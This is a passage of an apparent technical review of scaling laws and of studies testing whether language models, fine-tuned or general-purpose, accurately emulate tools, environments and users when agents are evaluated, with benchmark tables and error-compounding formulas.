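The two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given collection of text could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied one factor at a time. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read or the settings of its training algorithm left it on the same curve. Switching between the Llama and Mamba architectures barely shifted the curve, but changing the training text shifted it a lot.

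These are the losses of four models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens:

| Model | Training text | General text (average) | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

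The two Llama models perform differently on particular tasks even though they have the same average loss on general text. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, has less than half the other's loss on MMLU, a set of exam questions. It does slightly worse on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which tests physical common sense.

This is probably the best general evidence for the claim about emulators. A model's loss on the correct answer to a question is the same kind of quantity as an emulator's loss on the real response to a tool call. If the law extends to tool responses, a larger model trained on the same text should predict them better. It is uncertain whether it does, because the study's benchmarks consisted of common-sense and exam questions.

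A model's loss on the correct answers can also fall without the model getting more of them right. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, although its loss on the correct answers fell just as the law predicted. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) argues that losses of this kind require a closed set of answers and may still not track the performance people care about. A closed set is easy to find for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", or for a balance after a known transfer, but much harder to find for an email that the emulator has to invent.

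Lourie and Cho, two of the three researchers who had called downstream scaling laws unreliable, have since accepted the link for models trained on the same data. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), they and two co-authors call it the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss). They argue that models with equal loss should have equal capabilities, even when nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. They largely assume this, citing Mayilvahanan's team, but they also ran a small check in which they trained two variants of the transformer and plotted accuracy against loss on a few tasks, including an easier set of science questions. All the models fell on a common trend, but they were tiny, and the tasks had to be ones on which tiny models do better than chance.

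*Small-Scale Experiments* also suggests that poor tuning explains some of the irregularity. Trying 256 combinations of training settings at each model size yielded an accurate scaling law for loss, but trying only 4 or 16 yielded none. The paper suggests that this difficulty carries over to forecasts of task performance and gets worse there.

So the dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. Lourie, Cho and colleagues still hold that better loss does not always mean better capability, and they warn that changing the data breaks the correspondence. Lower loss should therefore most reliably mean better emulation within a family of models that differ only in size. With a new flagship model, developers almost always change the training text and the post-training as well. Those changes could improve emulation, for instance if the new text includes more records of tool use, but the fall in loss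 wouldn't show whether they had.

### How far a known loss narrows the forecast

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much error remains in predicting task accuracy when the loss is known exactly. For each of 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy from loss by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from chance to a ceiling. When given the true future loss of models not used in the fitting, the curves' predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average.

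Scores on many of these tasks do not vary much, so even a poor prediction can have a small error. On MMLU, the curve was off by 3.6 points, while guessing the average score of the earlier models was off by 3.9. The errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones.

Hu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to make the same forecasts. Its inputs were a model's accuracy during the first fifth of training and the model's loss on individual tokens, and its average error was 1.99 points. A version given only the early accuracies still beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten main benchmarks. So a model's early results on a task usually predicted its later results better than perfect knowledge of its average loss did. The forecasts covered later stages of the same training run, on models of up to 12 billion parameters, so they are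 weak evidence about the next generation. Still, a developer who wants to know how good an emulator will be would probably learn more by testing early checkpoints as emulators than by extrapolating their loss.

### Forecasting tool use from other tasks

Early testing doesn't help if the skill has not appeared yet, so Zhang, Yan and colleagues tried using other tasks as proxies. They wanted to rank several ways of training a model by how well the finished model would use tools.

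They scored 42 public benchmarks for alignment, which is how closely results on a benchmark correlated with results on T-Eval across 34 existing models. Coding, mathematics and other reasoning tasks scored near the top. To measure consistency, they trained one group of small models on different texts and another on the same source of text in different random orders. A task's consistency is the variance of its scores in the first group divided by the variance in the second. It was 57 for a Chinese reading-comprehension test and 0.88 for a Chinese inference test, where the random order affected scores more than the choice of text did. Tasks that passed a threshold on both measures received weights, and the forecast for a model was the weighted sum of its scores on them.

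The experiment covered six training configurations (two learning-rate schedules combined with three ways of filtering the text), each at 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Yan and colleagues counted how many of the 15 pairs of configurations each method put in the wrong order. Random guessing would reverse 7.5 on average. CIBench is a second tool-use benchmark, which they had not used to choose the weights.

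| Forecast based on | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted proxy tasks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unweighted average of proxy tasks | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Extrapolated scaling law | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Ranking by perplexity put 33 of the 60 pairs in the wrong order, slightly more than the 30 expected by chance. But the comparison is unfavorable to perplexity, because the configurations differed in their training text, a condition under which loss stops tracking capability, and because one of the three filters selected text for low perplexity.

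The title also slightly overstates the result. The near-perfect rankings came from checkpoints at or near the end of pre-training, and the tool use "emerged" when the researchers fine-tuned the models on tool calls. After 0.5 trillion of the 3.6 trillion training tokens, the proxy method put 5 of 15 pairs in the wrong order for the smaller models and 3 for the larger ones. The finished 1.8-billion-parameter models were within two points of one another on T-Eval, so repeating the runs might have changed the correct order, though Zhang, Yan and colleagues assume that it would not.

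The same method could in principle forecast emulation. It would involve running a few dozen existing models as emulators of the same real tools, scoring their fidelity, and looking for public benchmarks that correlate with those scores. But the benchmarks that best predict how well a model calls a tool may well be poor predictors of how well it emulates one. The agent in the landlord test has to plan and choose a payee, while the emulator has to copy a format exactly and stay consistent with its output from four calls ago. Even a successful forecast would only rank training recipes. It could show that one recipe will produce a better bank emulator than another, but both emulators might still report the wrong balance.

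### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Observational scaling laws extend this idea from training runs to models that already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced them in 2024, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how they work. Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, so a few underlying capabilities can account for most of the differences between models. Let $b_i$ be the list of model $i$'s benchmark scores. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most from model to model, supplies a matrix of weights $W$. The score $y_i$ on a new task is then a logistic function of the capabilities $s_i$:

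$$s_i = W b_i \qquad\qquad y_i \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta^{\top} s_i)}}$$

In a sample of 77 models, these laws predicted performance more accurately than laws based on computing power or parameter count. Testers can also use them without knowing a commercial model's size, data or loss, because they require only its scores. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such laws should also allow for systematic differences between model families.

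In the largest recent test of a related question, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicted the best attainable benchmark scores from pre-training compute rather than from other benchmarks. The paper fitted a curve that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of compute should score below, then tested it on models from the next period, about three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98%. Compute accounts for only part of this accuracy, since a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

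The boundary for hard mathematics problems kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Better training methods can evidently improve some skills the way greater size improves others. Calculating a bank balance seems closer to the mathematics, and knowing the error messages of an obscure payments interface closer to the knowledge test, so an emulator may need both.

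Zhang, Jin and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to their benchmark scores. Three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first rose clearly with compute. If fidelity depends mainly on that first component, emulators should improve as developers spend more on pre-training. If it depends on something else, such as a tendency to return an error code without explaining it, a model could improve on every benchmark without getting better at emulating the bank.

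## Do general-purpose models become better emulators as they grow?

Exam questions and tool-use benchmarks give only indirect evidence of how well a model would emulate a bank. Several teams have tested general-purpose models directly as emulators, without training them to emulate. Some had the model simulate the tools, and others had it simulate the user.

### Scoring the response and the state separately

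In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) compared emulated tools with real code. They began with 191 small software environments, such as a fund-management system and a phone-login service, in which each tool is an ordinary Python program. An agent called the tools for up to 30 steps per environment. They recorded each response, along with the stored data before and after the call, and selected 400 calls from 167 environments as test questions.

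For each question, the emulator receives the stored data, the call and the tool's source code. It must write the tool's response and list every change the call makes to the data. A program then applies those changes and computes two scores without using a language model. Response match is the share of calls on which the emulator's response is identical to the real one, and state match is the share on which the resulting data is identical.

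This task is easier than emulating the bank in the landlord test, because the prompt contains the whole hidden state and the exact rules for changing it, and the emulator has no earlier calls to track. But the scoring is stricter, because only the real program's exact output counts as correct.

Of the 400 calls, 100 leave the data unchanged, either because they fail or because they are operations, such as searches, that don't alter it. With reasoning switched off, seven frontier models got the state right on 97.5 to 100% of the calls in each group of such calls. On the 300 calls that do change the data, their accuracy ranged from 10% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 23% (Qwen3.5-397B).

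The near-perfect figure is less impressive than it looks, because an emulator that always predicted no change would score 100% on those 100 calls, 0% on the other 300 and 25% overall. The seven models scored between 32.5% and 42.3% overall, and Liu and colleagues found that many models predicted no change on updates that involved five or more changes.

The models predicted responses much better than states. On the 300 calls that change something, five of the seven models matched the real response 64 to 82% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 12% and 21%, but they tended to return the bare message without its structured wrapper. GLM-5 had one of the largest gaps between response and state accuracy. On 50 calls that each required five changes, it wrote the right response 45 times and the right state once.

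### One failed call

One of those five-change calls is `verify_otp`, which checks a one-time password. When it succeeds, the real program sets a "verified" flag, records the time, updates the record of attempts, marks the password as used and updates the session.

Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right response, but none predicted the state correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 missed the flag and the time. MiniMax-M2.7 missed the time and the session, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the time and the attempt record. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes, and its response was also wrong. Qwen3.5-397B listed all five changes but gave a time 34 seconds later than the computer's clock.

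All seven therefore score zero on this call, although some of their errors matter much more than others. A timestamp 34 seconds off would be harmless in most tests, but a missing flag could ruin one. The next tool to check the flag would treat the user as unverified, even though the agent had just read that verification succeeded.

Other errors contradict the prompt. In one call to mark a task as complete, the data given to the models listed the task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an error saying the task was already complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unfinished dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 reported that the task did not exist. Liu and colleagues suspect that knowledge of how task managers usually work overrode the facts in the prompt. If they are right, the extra knowledge that comes with size won't necessarily help a model emulate a particular tool more accurately.

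### Why a plausible response can be worse than a visible error

Suppose the emulated bank confirms the £950 rent transfer but leaves the stored balance at £1,200. The agent checks the balance, treats the payment as failed and pays again. The evaluator then flags the agent as careless for paying twice, although the emulator made the mistake. If the agent doesn't check, a program that inspects the final account will find no payment and mark the run as a failure, and in training the agent would lose reward for a correct transfer.

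Many of the errors in EnvSimBench did not show in the response. On calls with five changes, when DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro got the state wrong, the response was still right 73 to 90% of the time. Such errors do more damage than a garbled response, which a simple program could catch, allowing the tester to throw the run away.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 the figures were 22% and 27%, because their formatting was so often wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer where a mismatched response serves as a warning. That seems doubtful in practice, because checking for a mismatch requires the real response, which a tester who is emulating the tool doesn't have. Checking only the format would catch the missing wrapper, but it would also flag many calls where the state was right.

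Imperfect emulation does not always make a judge much less accurate. *Gecko* (2026) describes an emulator that validates each call's arguments before a model writes the response. When a judge assessed whether each task had succeeded, replacing real tools with emulated ones lowered its true-positive rate from 96.7% to 91.3% but left its true-negative rate at 87.5%. A "positive" here is probably a successful run, which would mean that with emulated tools the judge caught the same share of failures but wrongly failed a few more of the successful runs.

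### A size ladder with a missing rung

Liu and colleagues also ran three smaller Qwen3.5 models on the same calls, which makes four sizes including the 397-billion-parameter model from the main test. The last column is calculated from the scores they report for each group of calls.

| Model | Response match | State match | State match, no change needed | State match, change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
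| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.3% | 35.0% | 95% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.3% | 38.1% | 98% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 29.5% | 99% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0% | 42.3% | 100% | 23% |

Response match rises with each increase in model size. State match rises slightly, drops and then recovers. Of the 300 calls that needed a change, the 9-billion-parameter model got about 54 right and the 27-billion-parameter model got 19, a difference too large to put down to chance. The gap between the two smallest models could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop at 27 billion, which could be a quirk of that one model.

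The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, is also not quite comparable with the others, because it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, while the 27-billion-parameter model uses all of them. If size is measured by total parameters, a hundredfold increase raised response match by 67 points and state match by 7 points.

A tester who chose between the emulators by reading their responses would have picked the 27-billion-parameter model over the 9-billion-parameter one and ended up with a much worse bank.

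### Is the weakness independent of scale?

Liu and colleagues call the failure to track changes "orthogonal to model scale and general reasoning ability". They point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 does well on reasoning benchmarks but came last on state match. Their evidence is too limited to support so strong a claim.

DeepSeek came last partly because of the test conditions. When Liu's team switched reasoning on for all seven models, DeepSeek's state match on calls that needed a change rose from 10% to 19%, nearly level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20%. Comparing models from seven developers also cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in almost everything else too.

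The original benchmark also has only four to six calls at some of the higher numbers of changes, so a single call can move a score by 17 to 25 points. To fix this, Liu's team built a second set with 100 calls at each number of changes from 0 to 12. The seven models got the state right on 53 to 81% of calls with one change, 22 to 39% with two and 1 to 6% with five. On calls with one change, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 81% (95% interval 72 to 88%), was clearly better than DeepSeek-V3.2, at 53% (43 to 63%). Google does not publish Gemini's size, so outsiders can't tell whether size is the reason.

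Exact matching could hide an effect of scale on larger updates. If a model got each of five changes right half the time, independently, it would get the whole state right 3% of the time. At 70% per change, it would get the whole state right 17% of the time. A large improvement on individual changes would therefore look like a small one in the published score, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued about all-or-nothing metrics in general. Scores for individual changes at each model size would show whether this is happening, but Liu and colleagues do not report them.

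Compounding does not explain the whole decline, though. At 81% accuracy per change, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have got 66% of two-change calls and 35% of five-change calls right, but it got 39% and 5%. Larger updates evidently contain harder changes. Among failed calls with three or more changes that should have added something to the data, such as a log entry, models left out the addition in 68 to 79% of cases. The number of changes matters less when they follow a pattern. For example, one call blocked ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, and six models got all ten changes right.

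Some of the failures were unavoidable, because a tool that records the current time, or builds a transaction number from it, writes a value that no model can work out from the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' figures for six of the models, such values appear in 23 to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Leaving out the calls with these values would raise the six models' scores on calls of that size only from 8–19% to 10–25%.

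A fairer standard would accept a plausible time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) has a model compare each emulated response with the real one, and its scoring instructions allow reasonable variance in real-time data. Qwen3.5-397B would probably have passed the password call under a similar rule.

In this one family, increasing model size reliably improved the wording of responses but did not reliably improve the state. This falls well short of showing that scale makes no difference, especially since the largest model performed best.

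### Reasoning and a small specialist

Turning on reasoning moved state match on calls that needed a change by less than 3 points for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, even though a model that reasons can work through the tool's code line by line before it answers. The seven scores ranged from 19.0% to 24.7%, and GPT-5.4's did not move.

Liu's team had more success with a small model trained for the job. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 calls from environments outside the benchmark. It reached a state match of 45.3%, compared with 42.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. The difference is 12 calls out of 400 and could be chance, but even a tie would be notable because Qwen3.5-397B is about a hundred times larger.

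Most of the small model's improvement came from learning when to leave the data unchanged. Before fine-tuning, it already got the state right on about 22% of the calls that needed a change, roughly as often as the best frontier models, but on only 51% of the calls that didn't. Fine-tuning raised the second figure to 99%, which accounts for 48 of the 63 calls the model gained. A different training set of 5,000 examples raised the overall state match but lowered the score on calls that needed a change from 22% to 14%.

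### Imitating people's answers

When a model plays the user, no source code determines what it should say next, so it has to be judged against what real people do.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested this on 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality questionnaires. The model reads a multiple-choice question and a description of a group of people, and predicts what share of the group chose each answer. Write $P$ for the real shares, $Q$ for the model's prediction and $U$ for an even split between the options. The score is

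$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. (In practice the denominator is an average over the dataset.) Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that predicts 75% for A scores 75. A model that predicts 90% scores 0, the same as an even split, even though it identified the majority. Because the target is the whole distribution, disagreement between people does not create an irreducible loss here, as it would if the model had to guess one person's answer.

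The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. These models are now old, so the trend with size is more informative than the scores themselves. Within each family, larger models generally did better, and Hu and colleagues describe the gain as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds about the same number of points. But the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored −12.0 at 3 billion parameters, 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion, so the gain per doubling fell from about 10 points between the first two sizes to about 3 between the last two.

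This result is much more favorable to the claim about scale than the state scores were. One likely reason is that the score gives partial credit, so it captures gradual progress. Another is that the task rewards knowledge. Across eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy exam on which larger models have kept a clear advantage, but at only 0.48 with competition mathematics.

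More reasoning brought no meaningful benefit here either. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high moved its score from 27.8 to 29.0, while letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning is a poor model of people who answer by rule of thumb.

Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, helped most where people agreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Where nearly everyone gave the same answer, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more divided, and on the most divided questions tuning made the model worse. A tuned model tends to concentrate on one answer, so it matches a consensus better than a range of answers.

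Most testers use instruction-tuned models as emulators. These models may be good at the parts of a conversation that most people would handle alike, such as naming the right Hale when the agent asks, but poor at reproducing the range of people who are terse, confused or impatient. Multiple-choice surveys can't show whether this happens in a long exchange with an agent.

### Simulated users are too easy on agents

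Several studies from 2026 use τ-bench and its successors, which test customer-service agents. The agent uses tools to look up and change orders or bookings, a language model plays the customer, and a program checks the final database.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on 165 of these tasks and kept GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, and reached 77.8% with some. The simulated customers gave all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained. About half of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%.

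An agent that meets only such customers gets little practice at drawing out missing information. In the landlord test, a simulated user who writes "J. Hale, the one I paid in September" in the first message defeats the purpose of the test by volunteering the information the agent was supposed to ask for.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of realism into an index from 0 to 100. The measures cover the customer's style, how much information each message contains, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best of 31 simulated customers, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

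Size made little difference to the index. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and the larger GPT-4o 71.2. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 69.5, while Qwen3, a newer model with 235 billion, scored 71.1. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the index against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. A higher rating reliably went with a more realistic customer only among OpenAI's GPT models. In a small trial, a prompt that used the findings to describe GPT-5-mini's failings made some of its habits more human but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

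The index is imperfect because it relies partly on word lists to detect politeness or frustration, and because the people were paid participants playing a role. But the higher success rate, which is what would mislead a tester, does not depend on the word lists.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that using a newer model to simulate the customer can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on the retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the benchmark in training. Either way, a tester who upgraded the emulator might have wrongly concluded that the agent had improved.

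They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. With Americans it averaged 45.2%, but the errors on particular tasks were larger and partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with only 39% of people on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, and with 31% on tasks it had never completed in simulation. Part of the rise from 0% to 31% is a selection effect, since the agent would tend to do better on any retest of tasks chosen because it had failed them five times out of five. This effect does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although the figures are rough because there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

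The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average error in the simulated success rate was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

### Following the script

A simulated user can be unrealistic and still useful, as long as it does what the test's designer asked. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures how well simulated users follow instructions, rather than how realistic they are. Seven models played the customer in 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent, and each customer was scored against its private instructions. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the customer had broken its instructions,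 usually by giving information before the agent asked for it.

Such a breach hardly affects the agent's success rate, but it does make the task easier. In successful runs where the customer had said too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call.

Jain and Sandhu also found the same kind of silent error that occurs in emulated tools. In one successful run, a Gemma model playing a phone customer wrote that it was turning off Airplane Mode, but it never called the tool that does so, and the phone stayed in Airplane Mode.

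The most expensive model followed all its instructions less often than two cheaper ones when playing a customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 18 cents a run, did so in 78% of runs, compared with 85% for Gemma-31B at under 2 cents and 86% for Gemini 3.5 Flash at about 6 cents. Price is only a loose guide to model size, and Sonnet ran without extended thinking. The same language model wrote the criteria and scored the runs, and each task was run only once.

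Part of the problem seems to be memory. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulated user completed 62.8% of workflows correctly when the assistant replied only that an attempt had succeeded or failed. The same user completed 92.8% correctly when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, because the user no longer had to keep track of what it had tried. Making the simulated user track its own history, which testers can do without waiting for a larger model, cut the standard deviation across assistants from 12.4 points to 2.0.

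### Does a bigger simulated user train better agents?

Some evidence favours larger or more capable models. On a test of playing fictional characters, *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) reports scores of 0.659 for GPT-5.4 and 0.352 for GPT-5-nano. However, playing a character from a novel is quite different from emulating a bank customer, and the two models differ in generation as well as size.

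It is less clear whether larger models are better emulators for training agents. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment in which a small agent learned retail tasks with either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter model as the customer. After four rounds of training, each version of the agent did better with the customer it had trained with. Which customer was better for training depended on the customer used in the test and on when training stopped. With one training run for each customer and 34 test tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for the larger model.

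The most direct test comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter chat assistant, each with a different simulated user, and compared the results on 1,024 real requests. Some of the users were general-purpose models with a prompt to play a person. Others were models fine-tuned on what people had actually typed to chatbots. These figures show how often each trained assistant beat the original one:

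| Simulated user | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to play a person (Qwen3) | not tested | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages (Qwen2.5) | 67.9% | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Suh and colleagues conclude that size helps fine-tuned simulated users but not prompted ones. Their head-to-head results suggest a smaller contrast. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter prompted user beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 53.3% of the time (margin of error 2.7 points), so size probably helped slightly there too. For the fine-tuned users, the same increase in size gave a win rate of 56.8% (margin of error 2.8 points). The two ranges overlap, and neither margin accounts for how much the results might vary if the assistants were trained again.

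The benefit of fine-tuning is clearer than the difference in how the two kinds of user scale. Assistants trained with even the 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned user beat the original more often than those trained with the 32-billion-parameter prompted user. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people compare assistants trained with 14-billion-parameter users. The assistant trained with a prompted user beat the original 51% of the time, no better than chance, while the one trained with a fine-tuned user beat it 58% of the time.

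## Can models trained as emulators stay accurate over long runs?

In EnvSimBench, a 4-billion-parameter model that Liu's team fine-tuned for emulation roughly matched a general-purpose model a hundred times its size. But EnvSimBench scores one call at a time. In a real test, the agent may make dozens of calls, and each emulated response becomes part of the history used to produce the next. An emulator that is right on nearly every call could still spoil most long runs.

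Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested trained emulators on single steps and on whole runs in *From Word to World*. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to play five text environments:

- ALFWorld, a household in which the agent finds and moves objects
- SciWorld, a simple science laboratory
- TextWorld, a text adventure game
- WebShop, a shopping site
- StableToolBench, a large collection of tool interfaces, tested one call at a time

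The household, the laboratory and the game follow fixed rules, while the shop (WebShop) and the tool collection (StableToolBench) are open-ended. For every environment except StableToolBench, the training data were records of GPT-4o acting in the real environment, including its failed runs. Each rule-bound environment had 40,000 records and WebShop had 70,000, with at most 50 turns per record. The StableToolBench data were 160,000 single tool calls.

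### Accuracy on a single step

Li and colleagues gave each emulator the true history up to some point in a run and the agent's next action. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task was complete.

| Emulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 44% | 46% | 8% | 58% | 0% |
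| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 57% | 49% | 14% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 71% | 79% | 49% |

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o at emulating the household, laboratory and shop environments. With three examples, it was as good or better in every environment. This is probably because ALFWorld, the household environment, uses stock phrases such as "You arrive at bed 1", which no model can guess but a good one can copy from examples.

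Fine-tuning made far more difference than the change in model generation. On ALFWorld, the small fine-tuned model had an error rate of 0.13%, compared with 23% for the best general-purpose model. The comparison somewhat favors the small model because it was trained on tens of thousands of runs, while the others were given three examples.

Scores are lower further right in the table partly because the emulator lacks information. In ALFWorld its prompt lists the contents of every closed cupboard, and in SciWorld it describes every room. The other three environments provide no such list. When an agent asked one StableToolBench tool for the identification codes of Japanese banks, the real tool returned actual banks and their codes, while the fine-tuned emulator returned a "Nippon Bank" with the code 09876543. A bigger model might know more real codes, but in general no model can work out facts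 it hasn't been given, such as a customer's balance.

TextWorld's 71% is a different matter, because the game can describe the same room in several ways and exact matching accepts only one.

### Replaying the run in the real environment

To test whole runs, Li and colleagues let seven agents work inside the emulated environments, then replayed the agents' actions in the real ones. In the landlord test, that would mean recording the agent's calls to the emulated bank and sending them, in the same order, to a real test account. If the emulator had invented a payee, the replayed transfer would fail.

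The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. These are the averages over the seven agents:

| Emulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

In the rule-bound environments, most of what worked in the emulation also worked in reality. Less carried over in WebShop, mainly because the emulator could not predict search results. When Li and colleagues started each run with real search results and emulated the rest, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. They report this fix only for that agent.

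An emulator can have a high ratio and still give inaccurate success rates. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo had a ratio of 0.99 with the Qwen emulator, but its success rate was 50% in emulated runs and 37% in the real environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 46% of emulated runs and 66% of real ones. Ranking the two agents by emulated results would therefore put GPT-4-turbo slightly ahead, although Claude was 29 points better in the real environment. Some of the error came from how the emulator judged whether a task was complete, because Claude's actions succeeded 58% of the time on replay. The Llama emulator ranked the two agents correctly but shrank the gap to 6 points.

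Accuracy also depended on which agent was using the emulator. GPT-4o-mini often had ratios of about 0.7 or lower, and Li and colleagues suggest that it reached situations missing from GPT-4o's records. They compared a SciWorld emulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs with one trained on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. The mixture raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75. Future agents will also do things that are missing from current records. The rule-bound results are fairly reassuring on this point, since GPT-5 had ratios of 0.84 to 1.00 despite being much stronger than the agent that generated the training data.

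### What more parameters and more data added

Li's team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 emulators with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the rule-bound environments, accuracy levelled off at about 1.5 billion parameters and 20,000 training trajectories. In the open-ended environments, accuracy kept rising with model size. It also rose with more training data, up to about 70,000 trajectories on WebShop, and was still rising at 160,000 on StableToolBench.

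This is good evidence for the claim about scale, because the gains continued in the environments where emulators are weakest. But the largest model tested has 7 billion parameters, all the models come from one family, and the results measure single steps rather than whole runs.

In ALFWorld, agents' success rates with the emulators stayed close to those in the real environment in unfamiliar layouts and even in new types of room, so the emulators had not simply memorised the places in their training data. When each environment supplied only 1,000 examples, training one emulator on several environments at once also helped, particularly in TextWorld and WebShop.

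Accuracy that appears to have "levelled off" may still be improving. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is hardly visible on a chart, but it matters a great deal over a long run.

### How errors add up

Suppose an emulator makes an error on each step with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of what happened before. The chance that a run of $n$ steps contains no error is

$$\Pr(\text{clean run}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

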